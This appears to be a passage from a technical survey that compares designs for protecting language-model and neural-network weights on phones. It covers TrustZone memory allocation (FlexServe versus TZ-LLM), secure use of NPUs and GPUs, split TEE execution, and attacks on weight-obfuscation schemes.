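FlexServe delays wiping freed pages because Linux often overwrites a page as soon as it reuses it. A freed page stays out of the stage-2 table, so Linux can't access it, until Flex-Monitor has written the new contents or, if there are none, cleared the page. Reclaiming 8 GB took 0.08 seconds, compared with 0.73 seconds with CMA. That is about nine times as fast, although Wu and colleagues give the ratio as 12.6.

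The trusted application can give up pages in any order, so it has more choices than TZ-LLM. It releases a model's last layers first, but can also keep the first layers of several models at once. It allocates the KV cache in small units as the answer grows, and can encrypt the parts it has not used recently and move them to flash. The KV cache of Qwen3-8B, which is similar in size to Llama-3-8B, reaches a gigabyte at around 7,000 tokens.

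When an app uses two models in turn, FlexServe can load the second while the first is still generating its answer. TZ-LLM could in principle hold two models, but each would need its own contiguous region or would have to wait for the model above it in memory to be unloaded. Wang and colleagues tested only one model at a time.

#### Switching protection off

The stage-2 table slows down all normal-world software a little, so FlexServe turns it off when no one is using the model. But Flex-Monitor's code is in normal memory, so a compromised kernel could rewrite it while the table is off.

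A small part of Flex-Monitor therefore runs at EL3, in secure memory. Before switching protection off, this part stores a hash (a short fingerprint) of the EL2 part's code and data. Before switching protection back on, it computes the hash again and compares the two. The check takes 2.83 milliseconds. The EL2 part contains no weights or other secrets, so it doesn't matter that the kernel can read it while protection is off.

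### Is FlexServe faster than TZ-LLM?

Wu and colleagues also used a 16 GB board with the RK3588 chip, and kept 8 GB of its memory busy in most tests. FlexServe allocated 8 GB in 0.57 seconds, while CMA took 6.44 seconds. Almost all of the 0.57 seconds is ordinary Linux allocation, so the protection adds very little time.

The elevenfold difference may overstate FlexServe's advantage over TZ-LLM. At the four-thread rate Wang and colleagues measured, CMA would supply 8 GB in about 2.1 seconds, still nearly four times as long as FlexServe needs. CMA would also occupy cores that could be decrypting.

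Wu and colleagues did not run TZ-LLM, so the nearest stand-in in their tests is a TrustZone system that has a pipeline and uses the NPU but still gets its memory from CMA. In cold starts with one model, FlexServe produced its first token 1.85 times as fast as this system on average, with a range of 1.43 to 2.42 across models and prompts. It was 7.15 times as fast as the naive version on the CPU and 4.41% slower than an unprotected cold start.

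The paper's abstract gives higher averages, 2.44 times the stand-in and 10.05 times the naive version. These match the mean of the results from three tests: cold starts, several models with a cache, and agent workflows. The workflow test measures the time for the first model's entire answer plus the second model's TTFT, so the cold-start figures are a better guide to how quickly a single model responds.

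The advantage also depends on how full the memory is. With no background load, the stand-in was about as fast as FlexServe, because CMA had nothing to move. As the load rose, the stand-in's TTFT grew quickly, and FlexServe was up to 3.05 times as fast. Phones usually have little free memory, so the results under load matter more for them. At 10 GB of background load, even FlexServe slowed down with the 8-billion-weight model, because Linux began swapping to disk.

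FlexServe's 4.41% overhead is also lower than most of TZ-LLM's overheads relative to an unprotected cold start. But the inference engines, prompts and memory loads all differ, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### The dispute over the second page table

Wang and colleagues considered stage-2 page tables for TZ-LLM and rejected them, partly because the tables slow down other apps. When an address translation isn't cached, the processor has to look it up in memory. If each table has four levels, an ordinary lookup reads memory 4 times. Adding a stage-2 table can raise that to 24, because each step of the first lookup needs its own lookup in the second table.

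A hypervisor could start with 2 MB pages, which shorten the lookup, but taking scattered 4 KB pages for the model breaks up most of them. With 4 KB pages, Wang and colleagues measured an average slowdown of 2.0% on Geekbench, a set of common phone tasks, with a maximum of 9.8% on one test. Wu and colleagues found a similar average slowdown, 2.46%, on SPEC CPU, a set of processor-heavy programs.

Wang and colleagues argue that the overhead of CMA is temporary, while a stage-2 table slows the phone for as long as it is on. Wu and colleagues reply that FlexServe turns the table off when idle. This answers only part of the objection, because FlexServe must first release all the protected memory, so the table has to stay on if any weights are cached for the next prompt. A FlexServe user can therefore have a quick first token or no background slowdown, but not both, a tradeoff that Wang and colleagues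 had anticipated. By contrast, TZ-LLM's cache takes up memory but does not slow the processor.

Wang and colleagues found that other apps' Geekbench scores fell by at most 6.7% during prefill, but CMA can temporarily slow some apps much more. Wu and colleagues tested SQLite, a database, with 3 GB of data in memory while another program allocated 8 GB. SQLite's delays grew to as much as 3.27 times normal with CMA and 1.31 times with FlexServe. SQLite constantly reads from a large area of memory, so it slows down more than most apps when Linux moves gigabytes of pages.

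The second objection is that a stage-2 table, unlike the TZASC, does not stop devices that read memory directly, such as a camera or storage controller. An attacker could therefore program such a device to copy the weights out of Flex-Mem.

FlexServe blocks this route with the SMMU, which translates the addresses devices use through its own page tables. Flex-Monitor removes the protected pages from those tables and stops Linux from changing the tables directly. Wang and colleagues had objected that this kind of supervision slows Linux and adds privileged code. Wu and colleagues reply that Linux rarely changes the registers that Flex-Monitor intercepts. But drivers also update the page tables, often for every new buffer, and if Linux can't write to the tables, each update presumably has to go through Flex-Monitor. SPEC CPU uses devices very little, so the 2.46% would not include much of this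 overhead.

The defence also requires an SMMU in front of every device that can read memory. If a chip has a device without one, Flex-Monitor would have to control that device some other way, and the TZASC would not help because it treats Flex-Mem as normal memory. On such a chip, TZ-LLM's approach is safer.

### How much code each design adds

TZ-LLM adds very little privileged code. The table gives the lines of code each team reports, excluding TZ-LLM's NPU driver. Flex-Monitor's count includes its protection of the NPU, because Wu and colleagues don't count that separately.

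| Where the code runs | TZ-LLM | FlexServe |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted OS | 62 lines to map borrowed memory, 50 to reprogram TrustZone's controllers | not reported |
| Hypervisor and secure monitor | none | about 4,500 |
| Trusted application | 1,200 added to llama.cpp for the pipeline | 3,300 for the whole inference engine |
| Linux, which neither design trusts | 197 for CMA | not reported |

TZ-LLM's trusted application includes the OpenSSL library for decryption and llama.cpp, which is far larger than FlexServe's 3,300-line engine. Llama.cpp can run many kinds of model, while FlexServe's engine so far supports a few families such as Llama 3 and Qwen3. A bug in either application could leak the weights, but a bug in Flex-Monitor could expose the whole phone because it runs at higher privilege than Linux.

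A phone maker might also find that EL2 already holds the hypervisor that Android's protected virtual machines rely on. Flex-Monitor would then have to replace that hypervisor or become part of it. Wu and colleagues considered running the model inside one of those virtual machines instead, but decided against it because each one needs its own operating system in memory, and because the hypervisor's overhead would continue when nobody was using the model.

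## How can code in the secure world use the NPU or GPU?

Even with gigabytes of secure memory, a language model is slow if the CPU does all the arithmetic. Wang and colleagues measured a prefill of 164 seconds this way. With a shorter prompt of 128 tokens and Llama 3.1 8B, Wu and colleagues measured 30.06 seconds for the prefill computation on the CPU in the secure world and 1.94 seconds on the NPU in the normal world, which makes the NPU about 15 times as fast. However, their table of FlexServe's own operations lists 2.83 seconds for the same prefill, which would put the speedup closer to 11 times.

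The NPU helps much less once the model starts generating its answer. During prefill, the model processes many tokens together, so the NPU can multiply large matrices. During generation, it produces one token at a time, which leaves most of the NPU's computing power idle. FlexServe generated tokens only 24% faster on average than the CPU-only version. An app that summarises long documents therefore needs the NPU far more than one that writes long answers to short questions.

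### Why not move the driver into the secure world?

A driver starts a job by writing to the accelerator's control registers. The accelerator reads its commands and data directly from memory, and interrupts the CPU when it finishes. TrustZone can assign the registers, the memory and the interrupt to the secure world, so most of the difficulty is in the software.

Moving the Rockchip NPU's driver into the secure world would add more than 60,000 lines of code, over three times the size of the trusted OS that TZ-LLM runs on. Linux would still need its own copy of the driver for ordinary apps, and the two copies would take turns controlling the NPU. Each hand-over takes 32 milliseconds because the driver taking over has to set the NPU's power and clock frequency again and register the NPU with the operating system. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers, so even one hand-over per layer would add about a second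 to every token.

GPUs are harder still, because they need a runtime library as well as a driver. The runtime translates calls from the inference framework into GPU commands and compiles GPU programs while the app runs. For Arm's Mali GPUs, *GPUReplay* (Park and Lin, 2021) reports a driver of 45,000 lines and a runtime of 48 MB. Arm ships the runtime only as a compiled file, so someone porting it could not change it and would have to supply the Linux-like system it needs. Porting this software would also bring its bugs into the secure world. Researchers and vendors reported 46 vulnerabilities in GPU software in 2020 alone.

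### Assigning the GPU to the secure world at boot

The firmware can avoid hand-overs by giving the accelerator to the secure world permanently. *SecDeep* (Liu, Garcia and colleagues, 2021) proposes this for phones and embedded boards. At boot, the firmware marks the accelerator's control registers as secure, so Linux cannot reach them.

SecDeep also splits the inference framework, ARM NN, so that functions that read the actual numbers run in the secure world. Functions that need only an array's dimensions, such as those that configure the GPU for a layer, stay in Linux and work on encrypted stand-ins of the same size. The secure world checks a hash of the ARM NN code that stays in Linux and then prevents Linux from changing it. The trusted part is about 1,000 lines, while ARM NN has 232,000.

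The stand-ins make SecDeep slow. It took 3 to 5 times as long as unprotected GPU inference, mainly because of encryption and world switches. For SqueezeNet, a small image network, SecDeep took 240 milliseconds with the GPU and 287 with only the CPU, a saving of just 16%. Unprotected CPU code with vector instructions took 87 milliseconds. The paper's main reported speedup of 16 to 172 times is relative to CPU code without vector instructions, which is a weak baseline.

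These timings are also uncertain because Liu, Garcia and colleagues simulated secure access to the GPU. They could not implement it because the Mali driver is not fully open-source.

SecDeep protects the user's data, such as camera pictures. It assumes that the model is public and keeps the weights in normal memory, so it doesn't help a company that wants to hide them. Its encryption also leaks some information about the user's data, because equal numbers produce equal encrypted values. Many networks set a large share of their intermediate results to zero, and an attacker could probably see where the zeros are.

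Permanently assigning the GPU or NPU to the secure world could suit a security camera that has no screen. On a phone, it would take the GPU away from graphics, or the NPU away from ordinary apps, even when no protected model was running.

### Replaying what a driver did

In *Minimum Viable Device Drivers for ARM TrustZone*, Guo and Lin (2021) look for smaller drivers for storage and cameras, where the problem is similar. Linux's driver for SD cards has 25,000 to 30,000 lines, and reading one block takes more than 1,000 register accesses. They tried trimming three Linux drivers down to the functions a trusted application needs, but this took a lot of debugging because the drivers rely heavily on the rest of the kernel.

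Their alternative replays the driver's recorded behaviour in the secure world instead of porting its code. A developer runs the full driver on a trusted machine with sample requests, such as writing ten blocks, while a recorder logs every exchange with the device. Their tool turns each log into a template that accepts new data and new block addresses. In the secure world, a replayer of about 1,000 lines of code follows the template. If the device's response suggests it is in the wrong state, the replayer resets the device and tries again.

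On a Raspberry Pi 3, database queries were 1.4 times slower than with the native driver, and taking pictures was 2.7 times slower. Guo and Lin did not test accelerators. They also assume the secure world has a device to itself, which is reasonable for storage because many chips have several storage controllers.

#### GPUReplay

GPUReplay applies the same idea to GPUs. It works because a neural network usually runs the same GPU jobs every time, with different input. A graphics app needs the runtime to create new jobs as the user moves around, but an image classifier doesn't. The process is as follows:

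1. A developer runs the network once on the full GPU software, on a machine with the same GPU. A modified driver logs the register accesses and interrupts. Just before each job starts, it also copies the memory that holds the GPU's commands and programs.
2. To find out where the input and output belong, the developer runs the network on random numbers, and the recorder searches the copied memory for them.
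3. On the customer's device, the replayer resets the GPU, loads the recorded memory at the same GPU addresses and copies in the real input.
4. The replayer repeats the register writes and waits for the GPU's interrupts in the recorded order.
5. It copies out the answer and resets the GPU, so that the next program finds no leftover data.

AlexNet takes 45 GPU jobs and about 8,500 register accesses, and its recording compresses to 0.2 MB. The recording can leave out the weights, since the replayer can load them at run time like any other input. The OP-TEE version of the replayer has about 1,000 lines of code, plus 100 lines in the trusted OS to move the GPU between the normal and secure worlds.

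Using a replayer running in Linux, Park and Lin found that replay on a Mali GPU was 20% faster on average than Arm's own software, because it skips most of the CPU's usual work of preparing jobs. Their follow-up, *Safe and Practical GPU Acceleration in TrustZone* (Park and Lin, 2021), found that replay in the secure world took 25% less time than unprotected inference.

The replayer checks that a recording uses only permitted registers and memory before running it, but it cannot check that the recorded jobs compute the right thing. A malicious recording could plausibly copy the weights into the output buffer, so the secure world must accept only recordings signed by someone it trusts.

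Replay also requires a fixed sequence of jobs. Park and Lin report speeds only for image networks, which meet this condition. Language models are harder to replay because prompts vary in length and the KV cache grows with each token. A developer would probably have to make recordings for several lengths and pad each prompt to the next recorded length.

#### Recording for 80 kinds of GPU

A recording works only on the GPU model that produced it, unless someone patches it. Phones use about 80 GPU models, and few developers own them all. Park and Lin moved a recording from a low-end Mali GPU to a faster one by changing the page-table format and a few register values. The replay ran at between a quarter and an eighth of full speed until they corrected the setting that selects GPU cores.

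Park and Lin's follow-up, CODY, therefore makes the recording on the customer's own phone. A cloud server runs the GPU software but has no GPU. When the GPU driver reads or writes a register, the server sends the request over an encrypted connection to the phone's secure world, which performs it on the real GPU. The server never receives the user's input or the model's weights, because they aren't needed to make the recording.

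The network delay is the main problem. Even a small digit-recognition network makes about 2,800 register accesses, and waiting for them one at a time took 117 seconds over a mobile connection. CODY sends the accesses in batches and predicts the GPU's replies from earlier ones, rolling back if a prediction is wrong. This cut recording time from hundreds of seconds to between 10 and 40. In the published version, Park and Lin (2023) report a 20-fold reduction. Other apps cannot use the GPU during recording, but the phone has to record each model only once.

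### TZ-LLM splits the NPU driver in two

TZ-LLM needs no recordings. Wang and colleagues observed that running an NPU job uses only a small part of the driver, which they call the data plane. This part prepares the job's memory, writes the registers that start the job and handles the interrupt at the end. The rest, the control plane, manages power and clock speed and decides which job runs next.

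They put a data-plane driver of about 1,000 lines in the secure world and leave the control plane in the Linux driver, which needed 167 extra lines. Linux therefore never has to initialise the NPU again when it changes hands. A secure job runs like this:

1. The secure driver places the job's commands, page table and buffers in secure memory and gives the job a sequence number. It then sends Linux a shadow job, an empty placeholder that joins the same queue as ordinary NPU jobs.
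2. When the placeholder's turn comes, the Linux driver hands the NPU to the secure driver through a monitor call.
3. The secure driver blocks Linux from the NPU's control registers and routes the NPU's interrupts to the secure world.
4. It waits for any job that Linux had already started to finish.
5. It sets the TZASC to give the NPU access to secure memory.
6. It checks that it prepared this job, that the job has not already run, and that its sequence number is the next one due.
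7. It starts the job and waits for the interrupt.
8. It returns the NPU to normal mode and tells Linux that the placeholder is complete.

The order matters because the NPU can copy memory by itself. If the driver opened secure memory while an old Linux job was still running, an attacker could have written that job to copy the weights into normal memory. Waiting for old jobs before blocking the registers would also be unsafe, because Linux could start a new job just after the wait ended.

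Checking each job stops a hostile kernel from running a job twice or out of order. Jobs reuse buffers, so a job that runs at the wrong time computes on the wrong data. In the worst case, it might leave weights where the application reads part of an answer.

Wang and colleagues also limit the damage that a bug in the secure driver could do. The driver runs at EL0 like a trusted application, and the trusted OS gives it access to the NPU's registers but not any other device's. The TZASC lets the NPU reach only the regions that hold its own jobs, so a faulty command can't make it read another trusted application's keys. But Linux still controls the NPU's power and clock, so a hostile kernel could stall a job, and perhaps corrupt one by running the NPU outside its safe limits.

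### FlexServe puts the existing driver in a sandbox

FlexServe lets the secure world use the NPU through the existing Linux driver. Flex-Monitor, the hypervisor that protects FlexServe's memory, keeps a separate stage-2 page table for the driver. When the secure world needs the NPU, Flex-Monitor removes the NPU's registers and the driver's code and data from Linux's table and maps them in the driver's table. The driver can then start jobs for the secure world, but Linux can't read or change the driver.

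Flex-Monitor also edits the SMMU tables so that the NPU can reach only protected memory. This prevents even a badly written job from copying weights to memory that Linux can read. Flex-Monitor reverses these changes when the secure world finishes.

This design avoids the need to write a secure driver, but it relies on a driver that Linux controlled until just before the switch. Wu and colleagues argue that leftover state is harmless because each launch is independent of earlier ones. That seems right for the driver's data, but a compromised kernel could also rewrite the driver's code before the switch, and they describe no check for this. A tampered driver could start a job that places weights in the output buffer, and the trusted application might then send them out as an answer. Flex-Monitor could prevent this by checking a hash of the driver's code on every switch, much as it already does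 for its own code.

*StrongBox* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2022), an earlier system for GPUs, also keeps one driver in the normal world for both protected and ordinary jobs. It requires no hardware changes, and its measured overheads on a Mali GPU were 4.70% to 15.26%. Wang and colleagues object that StrongBox reserves a fixed block of secure memory and leaves the inference framework in the normal world, where an attacker could tamper with it. ASGARD avoids the driver problem by running the model in a protected virtual machine and giving that machine the NPU.

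Both language-model systems add little to the running time:

| Measurement | TZ-LLM | FlexServe |
|---|---|---|
| Token generation, relative to unprotected NPU inference | 1.3% to 4.9% slower | 0.57% to 6.29% slower |
| Handing over the NPU | 2.3% to 5.7% of generation time | 0.21 ms per switch |
| Launching one job | not reported | 1.28 ms, against 1.26 ms unprotected |
| Image networks in Linux that share the NPU with the language model | up to 3.8% slower than when both run in Linux | not reported |

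TZ-LLM's relative overhead is smaller for larger models because each NPU job takes longer but the hand-over takes about the same time. The results come from two boards with the same Rockchip chip, so they are weak evidence about NPUs from other makers.

Flex-Monitor's method could also work for other devices. Some phones have an encryption engine between flash storage and memory, and FlexServe could isolate that engine in the same way and use it to decrypt weights as they load. Decrypting on the CPU slows the model's arithmetic by 18% when the two overlap. Wu and colleagues' board has no such engine, but when they emulated one, time to first token fell by a further 16%.

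### When the NPU's own software is closed

A driver only delivers commands to the NPU, so another program has to write them. On Rockchip chips, this is normally the vendor's closed-source runtime, which runs a whole model as a black box. FlexServe couldn't use it, because FlexServe has to load and decrypt one layer while the NPU computes another.

Wu and colleagues instead used a community project that had reverse-engineered the NPU's commands. The project gave them one operation, multiplying matrices of 8-bit integers, and they built the rest of the inference engine around it. To approach the speed of the vendor's software, they wrote code that splits large matrices into blocks and overlaps the CPU's work with the NPU's.

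The unit that translates the NPU's memory addresses covers only 4 GB, but the 8-bit weights of Llama 3.1 8B take 7.5 GB. FlexServe works around this limit by switching between page tables, so that the NPU can access different parts of the model at different times. The limit is unrelated to TrustZone, but anyone who writes their own NPU code for this chip will face it.

A team without such a community project would be in a much worse position. Wang and colleagues concluded from Qualcomm's open-source Linux driver for its NPUs that they could extract a small data-plane driver from it too, but they built only the Rockchip version. A small driver is also of little use without a way to produce the commands. GPUReplay avoids this problem by recording a closed runtime's commands without interpreting them. The same approach might work for NPUs with a fixed sequence of jobs, but Park and Lin tried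 it only on GPUs.

### Firmware inside the accelerator

The designs above mostly treat the accelerator as trustworthy hardware, but some accelerators contain a small processor that runs its own firmware. *FAARM* (2025) reports that on Mali GPUs the normal-world driver loads this firmware without a signature check, so an attacker who controls Linux can load a malicious version. The MOLE attack did this to break GPU protection that correctly isolated memory and registers. It worked because the firmware runs on the GPU and can use any memory the GPU is allowed to reach.

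*FAARM* proposes that the secure monitor at EL3 verify the GPU's firmware before it runs. Existing designs could add this check without changing apps. Any NPU whose firmware is loaded by Linux would need the same check, so a team planning to use an accelerator should find out early what loads its firmware and whether anything verifies it.

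## What is gained and lost by leaving part of the model outside the secure world?

TZ-LLM and FlexServe keep every weight in protected memory, but they require changes to the trusted OS, the Linux kernel or a hypervisor, which an app developer cannot make. Split execution requires less from the device maker. It runs some of the model inside the TEE and the rest in the normal world, where the code can use the GPU and ordinary memory. An attacker who controls Linux can read whatever runs outside the TEE, so split execution protects the model only if the exposed part is of little use to the attacker.

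Running a whole network in a TEE can slow it down by up to 50 times, according to *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023). Researchers designed most split systems to avoid that slowdown, at a time when code in a TEE could usually use only the CPU.

### One inference, crossing by crossing

The simplest split divides the network at one point. Linux runs the early layers, copies their output into shared memory and invokes a command. The trusted application copies the data into secure memory, runs the remaining layers and returns the answer.

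Other designs pass work back and forth between the TEE and the GPU many times. The GPU runs the linear layers, such as convolutions and fully connected layers, which hold nearly all the weights and do nearly all the arithmetic. The TEE runs the non-linear functions between them, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Zhang and colleagues put the non-linear share of the computation at about 1.5%.

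Slalom, a 2018 system for SGX by Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh, set the pattern that many later designs follow. For one linear layer *g*, with input *h* rounded to 8-bit integers, it works roughly like this:

1. The trusted code draws a secret random number for each element of *h* and adds it, wrapping round at a large prime *p*. The result looks random to anyone who doesn't know the random numbers *r*, which act as a mask.
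2. It copies the masked input into shared memory and returns to the untrusted operating system.
3. The operating system passes the masked input to the GPU, which multiplies it by the layer's weights.
4. The operating system calls the trusted code again, which copies the GPU's result into protected memory.
5. The trusted code subtracts *g*(*r*), which it computed beforehand. Because the layer is linear, *g*(*h* + *r*) − *g*(*r*) = *g*(*h*).
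6. It checks the GPU's answer, applies the non-linear function and masks the input of the next layer.

Suppose a layer has a single weight of 3, the input is 5, the prime is 101 and the random number is 99. The input and random number add up to 104, which wraps round to 3. The GPU multiplies this by the weight and returns 9. The trusted code subtracts 3 × 99 to get −288, then adds 101 until the result is positive, which gives 15, the correct product of 3 and 5. The prime has to be larger than any true result, or the answer would wrap round too. Zhang and colleagues require only that it exceed 2⁸, which covers the 8-bit inputs but not the sums that a layer produces.

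The check in step 6 uses Freivalds' algorithm, which avoids repeating the multiplication. The trusted code keeps a secret random vector *s* and the product *Ws*, where *W* is the weight matrix. If the GPU returns *y* for the input *h*, *y* · *s* should equal *h* · (*Ws*). For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the check takes about 8,000 multiplications, while repeating the layer's computation would take 17 million. A wrong answer will almost certainly fail the check, because the attacker doesn't know *s*.

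Step 5 requires *g*(*r*), which takes as much arithmetic to compute as the layer itself and must be computed again for every new mask. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model's provider or the TEE do this in advance, and they leave it out of the running time. That is reasonable for a phone that labels an occasional photo, but a camera that analyses video all day has no idle time in which to prepare masks. Reusing masks would save work, but anyone who subtracts one masked input from another with the same mask gets the difference between the real inputs. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) reports weaknesses in language-model systems that prepare their noise in advance.

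### Why the number of crossings matters

Each crossing adds world switches, copying, masking and unmasking. The switches account for little of the added time. Several teams measured 150 microseconds per round trip on a Raspberry Pi 3, so the switches for crossing at all 17 of ResNet-18's main ReLU layers add less than 3 milliseconds. But those layers handle about 2.3 million numbers for a standard-size picture, or 9 MB at 4 bytes each, and the trusted application has to copy all of that in and then out again.

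Wilson and colleagues found a smaller overhead on real TrustZone hardware while building TEE-X. The first vector instruction after each entry triggers an extra interrupt, because the trusted OS has to record that the application is using the vector registers. They therefore kept calls between the client and the trusted application to a minimum.

Zhang and colleagues timed each part of TEESlice, their split system, on a desktop PC with SGX. The GPU accounted for 2.84% of the running time, although it did most of the arithmetic. Moving data took 35.61%, the private layers inside the TEE took 40.49%, and the non-linear functions took 20.96%. A faster GPU would hardly help this system, and moving one more small layer outside could slow it down if the move added another transfer between the TEE and the GPU.

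A model that processes a picture makes its crossings between the secure and normal worlds once, but a language model repeats them for every token. A 32-layer language model that makes one round trip per layer needs 3,200 round trips to write 100 tokens.

Crossings also affect secrecy, because each one can show the attacker another intermediate result. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Amulet* that an attacker who knows a linear layer's inputs and outputs can work out its weights. They compare twelve earlier systems and find that the number of crossings stays constant in those that cut the network once, such as DarkneTZ, and grows with network depth in those that keep the non-linear layers inside, such as Slalom.

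### DarkneTZ hides the last layers

Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues built *DarkneTZ* in 2020 mainly to protect a model's training data. In a membership inference attack, someone with access to a model tries to find out whether a particular record, such as one person's photo, was in its training set. Earlier research had found that the last layers reveal the most about membership, so DarkneTZ puts those layers in the secure world.

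In DarkneTZ, a developer uses two command-line options to choose which layers run in the secure world. One example in its public code keeps a digit-recognition network's two convolution and two pooling layers in Linux, and runs the three fully connected layers and the final softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, in OP-TEE. With the softmax inside, the trusted application can return only the top label and hide the confidence scores. DarkneTZ is designed to decrypt the protected layers inside the secure world, but the public code has encryption switched off, so a product would have to restore it.

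On a HiKey 960 board, which has a phone-class processor and 16 MiB of secure memory, hiding only the last layer of AlexNet cut the attack's precision from 84.7% to 51.1%, where guessing gives 50%. Hiding the first layers made little difference. With only the last layer hidden, anyone who controls Linux can still copy all the others.

Hiding the last layer added about 3% to the CPU time of an inference. Filling the secure memory with protected layers made the CPU time of a single inference up to ten times as long. The paper's abstract reports an overhead of up to 10% when the secure memory is full, but that figure is for training. Mo and colleagues attribute most of the increase for inference to starting the trusted application and allocating its memory, and they found no such increase on later runs with the model still loaded. A developer should therefore start the application before the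 user needs it.

These overheads are relative to the same CPU code running in Linux. DarkneTZ didn't use a GPU, though Mo and colleagues suggest running the exposed layers on one. Memory also limits the approach. A final layer for 1,000 classes took up 4 MiB on a board with only 5 MiB of secure memory.

### How much do the exposed layers reveal?

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the part of a model left outside the TEE helps an attacker steal the model. They sorted designs published between 2018 and 2023 into five families, according to which parts of the model stay inside, and attacked one system from each. Their attacker can download the public model that the protected one was built from and can query the protected one a limited number of times. This is realistic for many apps, because companies often fine-tune a public model on private data.

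The baseline is a model that runs entirely in the TEE and returns only labels. In the table, 1.00 means the attack did no better than it did against this baseline. The figures are averages over three networks and four datasets.

| What stays in the TEE | System tested | Accuracy of the stolen copy | Accuracy of membership inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | none | 4.28 | 1.39 |
| Last layers | DarkneTZ | 3.92 | 1.28 |
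| First layers | Serdab | 4.03 | 1.34 |
| Largest weights | Magnitude | 3.91 | 1.25 |
| Random middle layers | SOTER | 3.76 | 1.16 |
| Non-linear layers, with the other weights disguised | ShadowNet | 4.28 | 1.39 |

For ResNet-18 on a ten-class dataset, the attacker's copy was 95.91% accurate with no protection, 87.55% accurate with DarkneTZ, and 19.88% accurate when the whole model ran in the TEE.

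Putting more layers inside the secure world improves protection, but often only once nearly all of them are inside. For designs that protect the last layers, matching the baseline's resistance to model theft required running an average of 82% of the arithmetic in the secure world, and all of it in eight of the twelve cases. The amount varied so much between networks and datasets that Zhang and colleagues found no way to predict it without running the attacks.

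DarkneTZ's approach does better against membership inference, the attack it was meant to prevent. Putting an average of 16.5% of the arithmetic inside the secure world was enough to match the baseline, although putting only the last layer there was not. Mo and colleagues had reported near-perfect protection from one layer, but they hadn't considered an attacker who starts from a public model.

The attack study covers small image datasets, and its results depend on the protected model being derived from a public one. A company that trains from scratch gives the attacker less to start from, but a competitor could still copy its exposed layers and build on them. The same objection applies to VanNostrand and colleagues' branched network, whose early layers would run in the normal world.

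### Disguising the weights

Slalom masks the data but leaves the weights readable, because the GPU needs the weights to do the multiplication. This suits a cloud customer who wants to keep pictures private, but doesn't help a company that wants to hide its model. Later systems therefore send the GPU disguised weights and undo the disguise in the results.

Reversing the disguise must take much less work than the multiplication, or there would be no point in using the GPU. Rescaling or reordering *n* outputs takes about *n* steps. Undoing a thorough random mixture of them takes about *n*² steps, which can be as much work as the layer itself. Designers therefore chose disguises that are quick to reverse. ShadowNet, for example, transforms and reorders the filters of each convolution. Zhang and colleagues recovered 95% of its disguised weights.

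In *Game of Arrows*, a 2025 conference paper, Wang, Dong and colleagues found that the light schemes share a weakness. Scaling a list of weights changes its length as a vector, and reordering the lists changes their positions, but neither changes the direction of any vector. Fine-tuning changes the directions only slightly, so the vectors still resemble those in the public model. Across four language models and five schemes, an attack using this resemblance was about as accurate as if there had been no protection.

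Their remedy, ArrowCloak, changes the directions. For each list of weights *w* it computes

*w̄* = *p* · *w* + *q* · *v*

where *p* and *q* are secret numbers that differ for each list and *v* is a secret vector that all the lists share. It then shuffles the lists. Sharing *v* keeps the work in the TEE small. The trusted code multiplies the layer's input by *v* once, and can then correct every output by subtracting a multiple of that one result. On an SGX machine, ArrowCloak had 2.83 times less overhead than running the whole model in the TEE. The developer doesn't have to retrain the model, but does have to transform the weights and divide every layer between a GPU runtime and a trusted one.

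Liu, Ouyang and colleagues broke ArrowCloak in August 2026, about a year after it appeared. Their paper, *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, showed that the shared vector leaves a pattern across the whole set of disguised weights. Using only those weights and the public model, without querying the protected model, they rebuilt classifiers that agreed with the originals on 94.39% to 99.54% of inputs.

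They also rejected ArrowCloak's theoretical defence. Its designers had linked recovering the weights to Learning with Errors, a problem that cryptographers believe to be hard. But the designers only rewrote their own problem in the notation of Learning with Errors, which does not prove that their problem is hard. They would have to show that anybody who could break ArrowCloak could also solve Learning with Errors. Chiang and colleagues independently found a flaw in the same argument in July 2026.

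Using more secret vectors weakens the attack but doesn't stop it. When Liu, Ouyang and colleagues tested this on BERT, a language model for classifying text, increasing the number of shared vectors from 64 to 512 cut the rebuilt model's agreement with the original from 95.53% to 48.05%. The attack still recovered the hidden order of the weights almost perfectly, and each extra vector gives the TEE more to store and compute.

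Changing the secrets regularly can also backfire. According to *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026), each change produces another disguised version of the same weights, and an attacker may recover the weights more easily by comparing several versions. The paper also notes that ShadowNet exposes part of its mask to the GPU for speed. Given two broad attacks in about a year, a company with a valuable model should treat light disguises as a way to slow theft.

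### TEESlice retrains the model so that the exposed part is public

Zhang and colleagues blame the earlier failures on dividing the model after training it on private data, when the private information has already spread through all the weights. TEESlice divides the model first and trains only the part that will stay inside the secure world.

The exposed part, or backbone, is an unmodified public network, so an attacker who reads its weights gets only what they could have downloaded anyway. The private part consists of small extra layers called slices, each 18 times smaller than the layer it accompanies. A slice takes the output of one backbone layer and feeds a nearby later one. Training begins with many slices, scores each for importance and repeatedly removes the lowest-scoring ones, as long as accuracy stays within 1% of the original model's.

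At inference time, the GPU runs the backbone's linear layers, while the slices and non-linear functions run in the TEE. Data passing between the GPU and the TEE still needs Slalom's masks, because an attacker who saw a slice's inputs and outputs could work out its weights. A later version of the work, *TEESlice* (2024), keeps both the masks and Freivalds' check.

In the same attack tests as the five older systems, TEESlice scored 1.23 for model theft and 1.00 for membership inference. The theft score is slightly above the baseline, but a further test with more attack data found no significant difference. On average, only 4.95% of the arithmetic ran in the TEE.

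TEESlice ran at 41 to 86 pictures per second on a desktop PC with SGX and a GTX 1080 graphics card. The unprotected networks ran at 103 to 495 on the GPU, so protection made them between 1.4 and 12 times slower. Running everything in SGX gave only 1.6 to 7.7 pictures per second. Zhang and colleagues report an average speedup of 18 times over that baseline, but this overstates TEESlice's advantage, because it always uses ResNet-18 as its backbone. ResNet-18 is nearly three times as fast as VGG16 even without protection, so part of the gain over VGG16 came from switching networks.

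The average relative loss in accuracy was fairly small, at 0.34%. The worst case was ResNet-18 on a 100-class dataset, where accuracy fell from 79.94% to 76.79%, more than the 1% tolerance should allow.

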